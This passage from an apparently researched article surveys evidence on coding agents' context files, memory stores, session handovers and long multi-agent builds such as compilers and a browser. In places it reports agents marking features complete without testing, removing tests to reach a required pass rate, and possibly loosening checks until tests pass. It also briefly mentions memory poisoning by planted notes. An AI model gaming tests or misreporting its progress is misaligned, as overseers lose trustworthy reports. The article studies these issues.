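None of the changes in success was statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, so the result is only suggestive. Using a stronger model to generate the file didn't consistently improve the results either.

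The files failed even though agents followed them. Agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when a context file mentioned it, and less than once in a hundred tasks otherwise. With context files, agents also ran more tests and searched more files, and GPT-5.2 wrote 14–22% more reasoning. The higher cost comes largely from this extra work.

Descriptions of the project's layout didn't help agents find the files they needed to change. Agents took about as many steps to reach one of those files with a description as without, except for GPT-5.1 mini, which took more steps with one. It sometimes ran several commands to find and read the context file, although the harness had already put the text in its context.

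Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to instructions that the project doesn't already contain, such as unusual conventions. This seems right, but their tests measured only whether the code worked. METR's reviewers rejected some working patches for ignoring a project's style, and a context file might prevent such rejections without raising the pass rate.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) varied how the information reached the agent. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each condition, producing 288 usable runs in total.

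| Context supplied | Claude Code: runs passed | Codex: runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The full AGENTS.md file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| A project wiki the agent could consult | 55.6% | 52.9% |

This agrees with the ETH Zurich result but is only weak additional evidence for it, because Khatri calculates that a study of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The ETH Zurich work had already included Codex and Qwen Code, although Khatri presents the new study as extending that work from Claude to a second family of agents.

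Khatri examined the failures and found that in the runs that failed only a few tests, the agents had generally lacked skill rather than information about the project. In one task, for example, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a request had failed. Khatri reran two of these near misses, with 36 more runs across both agents, and the context file never turned a consistently failing task into a passing one.

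One context file, which contained a warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, did seem to save time. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the warning and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks and wasn't statistically significant, but one would expect a note like the one about `make test` to help the agent reach the same result with less waiting.

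A note can matter much more when the answer isn't in the repository. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested this on a project with two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved one of them, but nothing in the code showed which. Without a note from the earlier session, the agents guessed wrong every time, and with it they were always right. A leading model and Claude Haiku, a smaller one, did equally well. The test was small and designed so that only the note could help, but real teams also make decisions that they never record in the code.

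### Why two tests of past work disagree

Searchable stores can hold far more than a context file, including records of what an agent tried and what happened. Two recent studies of such records found very different results.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests whether experience from earlier tasks helps with new ones in the same repository. An agent first worked on the earlier tasks, and a model then turned each run into a short record of the bug, its cause, the fix and the general lesson. The benchmark includes a new task only if one of these records helped a reference model solve it more often. This left 111 tasks from 90 repositories.

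Five other models then attempted each task four times with its record and four times without:

| Model | Solved without memory | Solved with the record | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.1% | 67.1% | 0.0 (−5.6 to +5.9) |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% | +2.4 (−2.3 to +7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8% | 80.4% | +3.6 (−0.9 to +8.1) |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8% | 74.3% | +4.5 (−0.2 to +9.5) |
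| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.1% | 80.2% | +1.1 (−2.9 to +5.4) |

The interval for every gain includes zero, so none of the gains is firmly established, but all five models needed fewer steps with the record. Three of them also ran with an irrelevant passage instead of the record, and their solve rates were 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than with no memory.

The designers then tested four existing memory systems, which had to build their own records from the full history and choose one for each task. They ran each system with three models, and 11 of the 12 combinations did no better than having no memory. The other one gained 2 points, and the worst combination lost 5.5.

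*STRATUM* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. The full system stores information about the code, its history and the agent's own experience in a database beside the repository. The experiment used a simpler version with text search and a tool for saving notes.

One experiment used eight real bugs from two small Python projects. Claude Sonnet investigated each bug and saved notes on the cause and on what hadn't worked. Claude Haiku then started with an empty context and tried to identify the file responsible for the same bug. It succeeded in 21 of 24 trials with Sonnet's notes, compared with 6 of 24 when it could search only the repository. Its median token use fell from about 197,000 without the notes to 43,000 with them.

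The difference is too large to dismiss as chance, though the reported p-value is too strong because it treats three attempts at the same bug as independent. But the two studies asked different questions:

| | STRATUM | VibeMemBench |
|---|---|---|
| The later task | The same bug again | A different task in the same repository |
| The record | Notes from an investigation that had found the cause | A lesson from related work, or whatever a memory system retrieved |
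| Success without memory | 25% | 55–79% |
| What counted as success | Naming the right file | Passing the tests |

In the STRATUM experiment, the notes nearly contained the answer. That is still realistic, for instance when one session diagnoses a bug and another has to fix it. Haiku also succeeded in all eight trials when it had to search the combined notes from all eight investigations, but there were only 26 notes, far fewer than a project would collect over several years.

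Using a record for a new task is harder. *CoReMem* (2026) notes that a deployed agent has to write its memory before anyone knows what the next task will be. In a later session, the agent then has to recognize that an old lesson applies.

How a record is written also matters. VibeMemBench examined 231 cases in which a memory system had made a model do worse. In 69% of them, the system had found relevant history, but the record left out the fix or buried it in a long transcript. Only three cases were clear failures to find the right record. Two models that checked these labels often chose different categories, but they also traced most of the failures to the records themselves.

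In one case, the useful record was five lines long and named both the file and the fix. A memory system instead supplied 334 lines from another bug report, and DeepSeek V4 Pro went from solving the task in all four attempts to none. The researchers first suspected that old instructions in such transcripts were misleading the models. Removing those lines from a set of bad records helped, but removing the same number of random lines helped almost as much, which suggests that the records' length caused much of the harm.

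The models in VibeMemBench had less room to improve. In 42% of the combinations of task, model and memory system, the model had solved the task in all four attempts without memory, so a record could only lower its score. When a model had failed every attempt without memory and the record mentioned a relevant folder or name, the record raised the score 55% of the time.

Part of this pattern is regression to the mean. A model that succeeds on all four attempts at a task has sometimes been lucky, so on average it would do a little worse on a second set of attempts, whatever text it received. A model that fails all four can't do worse. It still makes sense that a harness could wait until a first attempt has failed its tests before supplying old records, to avoid distracting the model on tasks it can already do.

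VibeMemBench didn't include Claude or GPT models. They may make better use of a record, but they may also have less need of one.

### How often notes are wrong

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code. They checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders and estimated that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in ordinary README files, which developers write for people. Under the invented figures in the earlier example, a note could be wrong much more often than 2.2% of the time and still help.

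Projects also maintained their context files better than the reputation of software documentation would suggest. When a file or folder mentioned in a context file disappeared, projects corrected 61% of the outdated mentions, usually in the same commit that changed the code. The other 39% had been out of date for a median of 59 days when the study ended. Projects tend to correct an outdated mention immediately or not at all, but many of these files were new, and the researchers followed the typical mention for less than two months.

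Rules about the structure of the code were much less accurate. Of 184 rules about which parts of a program could use which others, at least 33 (18%) were already false when written. In one file, a rule prohibited using a Go package in business code that already used it in 107 places. Some of these rules seem to describe the design a team wants rather than the one it has, but most of the files don't explain this.

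When a context file conflicts with the existing code, agents tend to follow the file. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the context file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of the choices between the two conventions.

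Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of its 80 runs. It rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness, which presents the context file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of the agent. As a result, an outdated description in the context file has more authority than the code.

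The researchers then added a sentence to the user's context file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation and to report every conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting working code.

The sentence worked because the code was right in all 40 projects. The rules that Ghimire and Damian found suggest it could do harm when a team is gradually removing an old package. Most of the team's code may still use that package, so an agent told to copy the existing code might add more uses of it. The team can avoid this by stating in the context file which rules describe the present code, which apply only to new code, and what exceptions remain.

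A harness can also check for notes that may be out of date. *Codified Context* (2026) reports at least two cases where outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. Its remedy is a program that runs when a session starts and compares recent commits with a list of the files each document describes. If the code has changed and the document hasn't, the program adds a warning to the agent's context. A flagged document needs checking but may still be correct, since many code changes don't affect what it describes.

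Ding and colleagues warn that an attacker can also plant a false note during an ordinary session, and that it may take effect much later.

### Who removes old notes

Notes are easier to add than to remove, because removing one requires someone to decide that it no longer matters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving every instruction an owner, a reason, and a condition for deleting it. It also warns that frequent changes to a context file don't show that the file is accurate, because a new line may only repeat an old rule or preserve a workaround that nobody needs.

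Agents seem to rarely delete their own notes. In *Agentics*, the programmer theahura (2026) reports never having seen an agent delete its notes in thousands of sessions. At theahura's company, searching old transcripts didn't help agents with software tasks, because the team already kept detailed commit messages and documentation. The transcripts mostly added information that had been deliberately left out of the written record in earlier sessions. The company also has agents suggest changes to its saved procedures each week, but people accept fewer than 20% of the suggestions.

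The post describes one team's experience and gives no figures for the comparison. The company sells tools for coding agents, but the finding contradicted the premise of one of its earlier products, which was built around searchable transcripts.

*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes upkeep in much more detail. The project is a 633,446-line simulation program, developed almost entirely through Claude Code over eight months. Helwig built the memory system with the agent and reports on it as its operator, so this isn't an independent evaluation.

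Early in the project, in three sessions in a row, the agent proposed building a component that already existed, although the documents describing it were in its context each time. In response, Helwig added an inventory that the agent had to consult before proposing anything similar, and automatic warnings about existing components. The repeated proposals stopped, but both changes came at about the same time, so it isn't clear which one helped.

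At the end of each session, software now extracts possible decisions and dead ends from the transcript. The agent usually sorts these, and Helwig reviews the results in batches. They kept 59 of 154 decisions and 47 of 186 dead ends. Most of what the software extracted wasn't worth keeping, as at theahura's company.

When information conflicts, Helwig also has the agent trust running code and live output first, then facts it has established in the current session, then documents and stored memories, and finally what the model learned in training. Before building on an old note that names a function, the agent has to check that the function still exists, but it doesn't need to recheck facts from the current session. These rules require more work from the agent than Xu and Wu's sentence does, but they cover stale memories in general, not only coding conventions.

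The memory software also needs monitoring, because an agent may not notice when its memory search stops working. At the start of each session, eleven checks test for problems such as an outdated index or an unresponsive search service. Over two months, small programs that read and write the memory failed in 85 of 78,933 runs. All but one of the failures came in the first three weeks.

These figures show that the software ran reliably, but not that the notes were true or useful. For ten days, Helwig also recorded each time the system added memories to a prompt. It did so three times in 68 prompts. Helwig judged all three additions relevant, but two were made to automatic messages that left nothing for the agent or a person to decide.

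Helwig had no comparison period without the memory system and didn't measure the time spent maintaining it. Helwig has published a plan to switch off the automatic additions for 14 days and count how often the agent starts to rebuild something that already exists.

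## How a project is handed from one session to the next

Besides notes that can help in any session, such as the right test command, a project that spans many sessions needs a record of what is finished, what comes next and whether the program worked when the last session ended. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares this to a team of engineers who take over from one another, each starting work without knowing anything about what the last one did. The usual solution is a fixed routine for the start and end of every session.

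### The handover routine

Suppose the online shop wants customer accounts, and an agent has split the work into 40 features. Session 12 might go like this:

1. The agent reads the progress file, the latest commits and the list of features. The file says that session 11 finished saved addresses.
2. It starts the shop and runs the existing tests, which all pass.
3. It picks one unfinished feature, the order history.
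4. It writes the code, runs the tests again and opens the new page in a browser.
5. It marks the feature as finished and adds a few lines to the progress file, including a warning that the page loads slowly for customers with many orders.
6. It commits the code, the list and the progress file together.

An agent that runs the tests before editing anything knows that any failure came from an earlier session, which can save it from searching for the fault in its own code. Committing the notes with the code keeps them consistent. If the agent committed only the code before its session ended, the notes would still list the order history as unfinished, and the agent in session 13 might build it again.

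Working on one feature at a time also limits the damage from a bad session. If session 12 leaves the shop broken, the agent in session 13 can return to session 11's commit and lose only the work on one feature, as long as the code in that commit worked.

### Anthropic's 2025 harness

Anthropic published its version of the routine on 26 November 2025. Its engineers had found that even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, couldn't build a finished web application from a request like "build a clone of claude.ai".

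According to a summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The next session found half-written, undocumented code, had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic application working again. Later in a project, a new session would see how much already existed and declare the job done. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

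Anthropic's solution gives the first session its own prompt. The agent in this session, called the "initializer agent", writes an `init.sh` script, a progress file and a list of features, then makes the first commit. For the claude.ai copy, the list had more than 200 entries. One entry requires the New Chat button to create a fresh conversation, lists five steps for checking this, and ends with a field that shows whether the feature passes. Every entry is initially marked as failing. The team stored the list as JSON, a strict format for structured data, because its models were less likely to overwrite the list in that format (AI Engineer, 2026).

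Each later session makes a limited amount of progress and must leave the code clean enough for a developer to start something new without tidying up first. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) adds that the agents tested their work with tools such as Puppeteer, which operates a web page much as a user would.

An agent can decide whether the project is finished by counting the failing entries in this list. But agents update the entries themselves, so an agent can still mark a feature as passing too early. The list also depends on the agent in the first session, which writes it before any code exists. If that agent leaves out a feature, agents in later sessions have little reason to build it.

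In a version of this harness on PyPI, a site for sharing Python software, the first session writes 200 test cases, and each later session takes 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, the whole application would take between 17 and 50 hours.

Newer models need less of this structure, so the engineer behind Anthropic's three-agent harness could drop its separate stages. The engineer first tried cutting the harness back all at once, which made the results worse and left it unclear which parts mattered, and then switched to removing one component at a time. The planner was still useful with Opus 4.6, because without it the builder started coding straight from the short request and produced an application with fewer features.

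### The Ralph Wiggum loop

Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, describes a much simpler method, named after a character in *The Simpsons*. The whole harness around the coding agent is one line:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The loop sends a file of instructions to Claude Code, waits for the session to end, and starts another with the same file. It never stops by itself. Any progress that carries over to the next session has to be saved in the project's files.

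Huntley used the loop to build a programming language called CURSED. A folder of specifications describes the language, `fix_plan.md` lists the remaining work in order of priority, and `AGENT.md` explains how to build and run the project. In each session, the agent reads the specifications and the plan, chooses the most important item, searches for existing code, and writes what is missing. When the tests pass, it updates the plan and commits it with the code. If it had to try several commands before finding the right one, it also corrects `AGENT.md`.

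The agent is also instructed to write down why each test matters, because the next session won't have the reasoning that led to the test. Huntley found that these comments help the agent decide in later sessions whether to repair, change or delete a failing test.

Huntley concedes that rereading the specifications in every round is wasteful. Suppose five items take 50 steps each, every step adds 2,000 tokens, and a fresh session needs ten extra steps to work out where the project stands. Without caching, a single session of 250 steps would process 62.75 million tokens, while five sessions of 60 steps would process 18.3 million. With perfect caching, the provider would compute 500,000 new tokens for the long session and 600,000 for the short ones. Under these invented figures, starting afresh adds at most 20% to the tokens computed, provided the handover keeps the extra steps to ten per session.

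An agent in the loop may miss an existing function when it searches and write a second one, or it may write a placeholder that compiles but does nothing useful. Huntley adds an instruction for each such failure. Sometimes he wakes up to a program that doesn't compile and that the loop can't repair. He then has to either reset the repository to an earlier commit or write new instructions to rescue the work. Once, the error messages filled Claude's entire context window, so he gave them to Google's Gemini and had it write a repair plan.

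The plan also drifts off course, so Huntley has deleted it several times and had agents write a new one by comparing the code with the specifications. This works because the agents can work out almost everything in the plan again from the code and the specifications.

Huntley expects the method to get a new project about 90% finished, but he would never use it on an existing one and considers an experienced engineer essential. This is one developer's account of a language that was still unfinished, in a repository full of temporary files.

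Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plug-in for Claude Code, adds a maximum number of rounds, which limits the cost. It also adds a phrase, such as "DONE", that ends the loop when the agent writes it, so the agent could again declare the job finished too soon.

### The accepted version in EvoX Genesis

In the Ralph loop, each agent commits its own work, and the next session inherits it. EvoX Genesis, a system from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, requires a second agent to review the work first. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, describe an agent's starting point with two coordinates:

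w = (v, p)

Here v is the accepted version of the project and p is a folder in it. The agent can read the whole project, but its permission to edit is tied to its folder. A "manager" agent can pass part of its task to a new agent in a subfolder q:

(v, p) ⇝ (v, q)

The version stays the same, because handing out work doesn't change the project. The new agent makes its changes in a separate worktree and returns them with a report. The manager checks them against the compiler's messages, the regression tests, the limits of the task and the rest of the program. It can accept the changes, ask for improvements or reject them. Only acceptance creates a new version:

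(v, p) → (v′, p′)

The folder p′ is normally the same as p, unless the change moved, renamed or deleted it. After a rejection, the project stays at v.

Genesis calls a session an episode and discards the agent's conversation when the episode ends. It builds the next agent's input from the `CONTEXT.md` files between the top of the repository and that agent's folder. An agent working on one part of a compiler would therefore start with the notes for the whole project and for that part, but not the notes for other parts. Lessons from a rejected attempt survive only if an agent commits them to a context file, a test or another record.

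The review isn't fully independent, because in the compiler project below the managers ran on the same model as the agents they reviewed.

### A C compiler built in 1,019 episodes

Between 2 and 7 August 2026, Genesis built a C compiler. The repository started with two configuration files and no compiler code. Over 123.4 hours, the system recorded 1,019 episodes, with up to 29 running at once and a median length of just under 13 minutes. The finished compiler had 219,676 lines of Rust. Using the model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost US$44.38.

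The most informative test used Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. The agents' test software compiled 100 of these with both the new compiler and Clang, an established one, and compared the results. It repeated the test on the same 100 programs after a round of repairs, and again after a later revision:

| When | Passed | Failed to compile | Gave a wrong result | Timed out with both compilers |
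|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs | 61 | 29 | 6 | 4 |
| After the repairs | 93 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| After a later revision | 93 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The repairs broke none of the 61 programs that already worked, and the later revision broke none of the 93 that worked by then. The seven programs that timed out also timed out with Clang, so they aren't evidence of a fault in the new compiler. But the agents had used these same programs to find and fix the bugs, so a fresh set from Csmith would have been a better test of how the compiler handles other programs.

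The compiler also passed all 220 tests in a public C test set and 32 of 36 programs from LLVM, the larger project that includes Clang. The other four needed non-standard extensions to C. The compiler also compiled the database program SQLite, which then answered a set of test queries correctly.

Of 1,015 episodes that Huang and colleagues could place in the project's history, 929 (92%) contributed commits that led to the final version. Another 78 changed nothing, and five produced work that never entered the project. The high share may mean that the agents did good work, that the managers sent work back until it was good, or that the review was lenient. A commit counts as leading to the final version even if later commits replaced every line of it.

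Review sometimes came after a mistake had entered the repository's history. About 69 hours into the project, an agent accidentally committed a 74,107-line file of compiler output. Its manager removed the file three seconds later.

### From GLM 5.2 to DeepSeek V4 Flash

Huang and colleagues studied a change of model in a separate C compiler project, which GLM 5.2 had built in 137 hours for $763. They continued the project twice from the same commit, once with GLM 5.2 and once with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both runs had the same files and the same short instruction to finish the remaining work and reach a 100% pass rate, but neither had the earlier conversations.

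| | Starting compiler | GLM 5.2 continues | DeepSeek V4 Flash takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further time | – | 22.0 hours | 17.1 hours |
| Agents started | – | 98 | 178 |
| Further model charges | – | $168 | $7.49 |
| The project's own unit tests | 1,136 | 1,226 | 1,350 |
| LLVM test cases passed | 1,558 of 1,870 | 1,445 of 1,448 | 1,820 of 1,820 |

The files evidently contained enough for DeepSeek to understand and extend a project that another model had built.

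The LLVM scores aren't comparable between models, because each run changed the list of tests. The test software also mishandled a marker at the end of the expected output, which caused 190 false failures for the starting compiler. With this corrected, the compiler passed 1,748 of the 1,870 cases, or 93.5%.

The DeepSeek run then removed 50 cases. Two were helper programs rather than tests, and two were for a type of processor the compiler didn't target. Others used features the compiler didn't support, such as integers of arbitrary size. Even if all 50 count as failures, the final compiler passed 97.3% of the original list, still an improvement. The GLM run excluded 422 cases under its own rules, so its score is much harder to compare with the starting score.

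Telling agents to reach 100% is risky when they also control the list of tests, because they can get there by removing tests instead of fixing the program. The EvoX team could trace the removals only because the agents had recorded them in the repository.

### Translating old code and drawing web graphics

Genesis also translated 13 parts of MESA, a program for modelling stars, from Fortran to Rust, though two of the parts cover only some of the original functions. The translation took 33 hours and $10.64 in model charges. The original program provided an independent check, and on six calculations the two versions gave identical results or differed by at most about three parts in a billion.

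A more detailed test showed a larger difference, of about three parts in a hundred million, because the original program stored some intermediate values with less precision than the translation did. If the agents had treated the old output as perfect, they might have made the new version less accurate to match it.

In another project, Genesis built software for drawing WebGL, the 3D graphics used on web pages. The final version passed 2,017 of 2,019 pages of standard tests, at a reported cost of $36. Between two earlier checks, the agents' changes had made 39 failing pages of the WebGL2 tests pass but caused five others to fail. Rerunning the same tests exposed these regressions, and later work fixed them.

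The software did worse on complete scenes. Only 16 of 38 selected scenes from the graphics library three.js matched their reference images closely enough to pass, although an ordinary browser's output also differed from some of these images. The standard tests mostly check the software's responses to individual commands, so a score of 99.9% is weak evidence of how a whole scene will look.

Each of these projects was run only once, with no comparison, so it isn't clear whether Genesis succeeded because of its reviews, its folder notes, its outside tests or simply a capable model. The researchers plan to vary how the work is organized and, in a separate experiment, to change the notes that agents inherit while keeping the code fixed.

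### Anthropic's compiler and Cursor's browser

Six months before the Genesis run, Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, had set a similar task with a much simpler harness. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents running in loops like Ralph's, each in its own isolated container with a copy of the repository. Agents claimed tasks themselves, without a manager, by committing a small text file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the slower one to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the file.

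This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because that is one huge task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve that selection, and further trials could narrow it down. This let different agents fix different bugs in different files.

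| | Carlini's compiler | Genesis compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Sessions | Nearly 2,000 | 1,019 recorded |
| Duration | Two weeks | 123.4 hours |
| Tokens | About 2.1 billion | 4.2 billion |
| Model charges | Just under $20,000 | $44.38 |
| Size | 100,000 lines | 219,676 lines of Rust |
| Most demanding program compiled | Linux 6.9, on three types of processor | SQLite |
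| Known defects | Needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86; buggy assembler and linker; slow output; fails on some projects | Fails four LLVM programs that use non-standard extensions |

Genesis used about twice as many tokens as Carlini's project, but its bill was lower because its tokens were much cheaper. Its compiler has twice as many lines, but Carlini's passed the harder practical test by building a working Linux system. Genesis's list of defects may be short partly because its tests were less demanding.

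Carlini's compiler seems to have been close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could manage. The code it generated for the first stage of booting Linux on x86 exceeded 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that stage. Even with every optimization on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with none. Near the end, new features and fixes often broke existing functionality, so Carlini had to add stricter automatic checks on each commit. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

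Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, ran a larger team, with hundreds of agents working at once on a single project. They wrote more than a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens. Even one trillion would be nearly 240 times the total for the Genesis compiler. One result was FastRender, a web browser of about a million lines that took several weeks to build.

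Unlike Carlini, Cursor gave its agents fixed roles. Willison (2026) explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The Decoder quotes Cursor as saying that hundreds of workers could add code to the same branch with few conflicts. Carlini's 16 agents frequently ran into conflicts. Planning may explain the difference, but the projects also used different models and differed in how easily the work could be divided. A low number of conflicts also doesn't show whether Cursor's browser displays pages correctly.

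### What people supplied

The agents in these projects wrote nearly all the code, but people decided what to build and how to judge it.

| | CURSED, with the Ralph loop | Carlini's compiler | Genesis compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Specifications that Huntley developed in conversation with an agent | A compiler without outside components that could build Linux | The language, overall structure and target processors |
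| Checks | The Rust compiler, and instructions to write tests | Public test suites, real software projects and GCC as a reference | Public test suites and real programs |
| Limits | Usually one item per session, with only one helper agent running builds and tests | No internet access | At most 8 levels of delegation, 15 retries and 128 turns per ordinary episode |
| Restarts and rescues | Resets, new plans and new instructions | Automatic restarts; new tests when agents repeated a mistake | Automatic episodes; people started a second phase after 24 hours |

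Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and the model charges don't include this work. For example, the test software printed only a few lines so that its output wouldn't fill the context. It also offered a quick run on 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours on the full set. Each agent always got the same sample, which made regressions easy to spot, but the samples differed between agents so that together they covered more of the tests.

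Cursor's engineers also chose a model for each role. They found that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which was trained specifically for programming. But they concluded that the wording of the instructions mattered more than the model or the harness.

Mistakes in the material people give an agent can last longer than mistakes in its code. Huntley's specifications for CURSED defined the same keyword twice, with conflicting uses, and the error went unnoticed for a month. Restarting the agent did not help, because each new session read the same faulty specifications. Huntley later instructed the agents to correct inconsistencies in the specifications as well as in the program.

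## Whether the software holds up over many rounds of change

Code can carry a mistake from one session to the next, as Huntley's faulty specifications did. Any doubts the agent had about its code are in that session's context, but the next agent usually gets only the code, with nothing marking the doubtful part. It treats the code as the way the project works, calls it from new places and copies its conventions. Anyone who later corrects the original mistake has to correct these additions too.

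Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, give an example from a Python library that reads patches. An agent had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the string, and the function failed tests the agent couldn't see. In a new session, the agent had to make another part of the library accept strings. It found its earlier code, reused it and failed again. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the human developers' version instead.

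### A duplicate that passes every test

Suppose the online shop's `delivery.py` charges €4.95 on orders below €50, and an agent has to show this charge on the basket page. It overlooks the existing function and writes a second one in `basket.py` with the same rule. It tests the new function on orders of €20 and €80, and both tests pass.

In the next session, the shop raises the limit to €60, and the agent updates `delivery.py` and its tests. In the one after that, the shop wants the checkout to refuse any order whose total differs from the total in the basket. For an order of €55, the three changes look like this:

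| Change | Delivery charge in the basket | Delivery charge at checkout | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Show the charge in the basket | €0 | €0 | All pass |
| 2. Raise the limit to €60 | €0 | €4.95 | All pass |
| 3. Refuse orders whose totals differ | €0 | €4.95 | A new test with a €55 order fails |

The code for the third change is correct, but it fails because of a duplicate from two sessions earlier, in a file the agent may have had no reason to open. The agent might find the old limit in `basket.py`, or it might loosen the new check until the test passes. Some customers have been seeing the wrong price since the second change.

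### What agents lose by inheriting their own code

An agent can fail a later task because the task is hard or because the code it starts from is bad. To separate the two, Pan and colleagues built SWE-Maintain, which has 100 sequences of three changes each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each second and third change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Each attempt was a new session, so only the repository carried over. The researchers ran five coding systems, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

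The table shows how often an agent completed the new task with all the earlier tests also passing:

| Tasks, grouped by the state of the agent's own code | Number | Starting from developers' code | Starting from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Own code already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Own code passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

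The result in the second row is poor partly because of the scoring, which counts an inherited failure against the agent until the agent fixes it. But agents were also 7.6 percentage points less likely to solve the new task when they inherited failures. Across all later tasks, the gap on the new task alone grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third.

An ordinary project would probably lose less, partly because the agents here never saw the tests and could not directly tell what they had broken. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched inputs, which can happen when an agent names something differently from the developers.

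Pan and colleagues conclude that agents leave behind broken behaviour rather than code that is harder to maintain. The third row supports this for short sequences. But the developers' changes had a median of only 17 lines outside the tests, in projects that people had mostly written, so badly structured agent code had little chance to build up.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss with bugs chosen because their fixes overlap. The benchmark has 304 bugs in 100 chains. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing context, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when all the earlier fixes were correct, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier fixes. The drop was sharpest for the last bugs in a chain. Keeping the conversation from one bug to the next barely helped, with 36.9% of bugs fixed.

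Some agents had changed code they didn't need to. In Amaranth, a hardware design tool, an agent rewrote three files unrelated to its bug. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. Other agents had left out necessary changes. In MONAI, a medical imaging library, an agent edited the two files named in the bug report but not three others that needed supporting changes. Because of this, a later fix failed even though the agent had edited the right file correctly.

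The failures also cluster. If each bug were an independent attempt with a 36.5% chance of success, agents would fix every bug in about 5% of three-bug chains, but they did so in 17.0%. With correct earlier fixes, the same calculation gives 20%, which matches the actual figure. This is probably because later fixes build on the first, so a bad first fix makes them more likely to fail. Later changes don't always break earlier work. Huang and colleagues found that all 93 tests that had passed before in the Genesis compiler still passed after a later revision.

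### Programs that agents write from the start

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts with an empty folder instead of human-written code and extends its own program through three to eight checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification but not the earlier conversation. One problem starts with a search tool for Python files, then adds other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal design and build on it at later checkpoints.

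A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all its hidden tests and those of the earlier checkpoints. The benchmark also measures two aspects of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. Each function f has a "mass":

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

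CC is the number of independent paths through the function, which rises with every added condition or loop, and SLOC is its number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that is in functions with CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with CC 20 and 100 lines, and ten with CC 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones total 200, so erosion is 0.5. If an agent implements the next feature by adding five paths and 21 lines to the large function, erosion rises to 275/475, or 0.58.

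Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes newer models than the paper does. The last row below gives the average for 473 human-run Python projects that Orlanski and colleagues measured for comparison.

| Model and effort setting | Passed all tests | Passed the new checkpoint's tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
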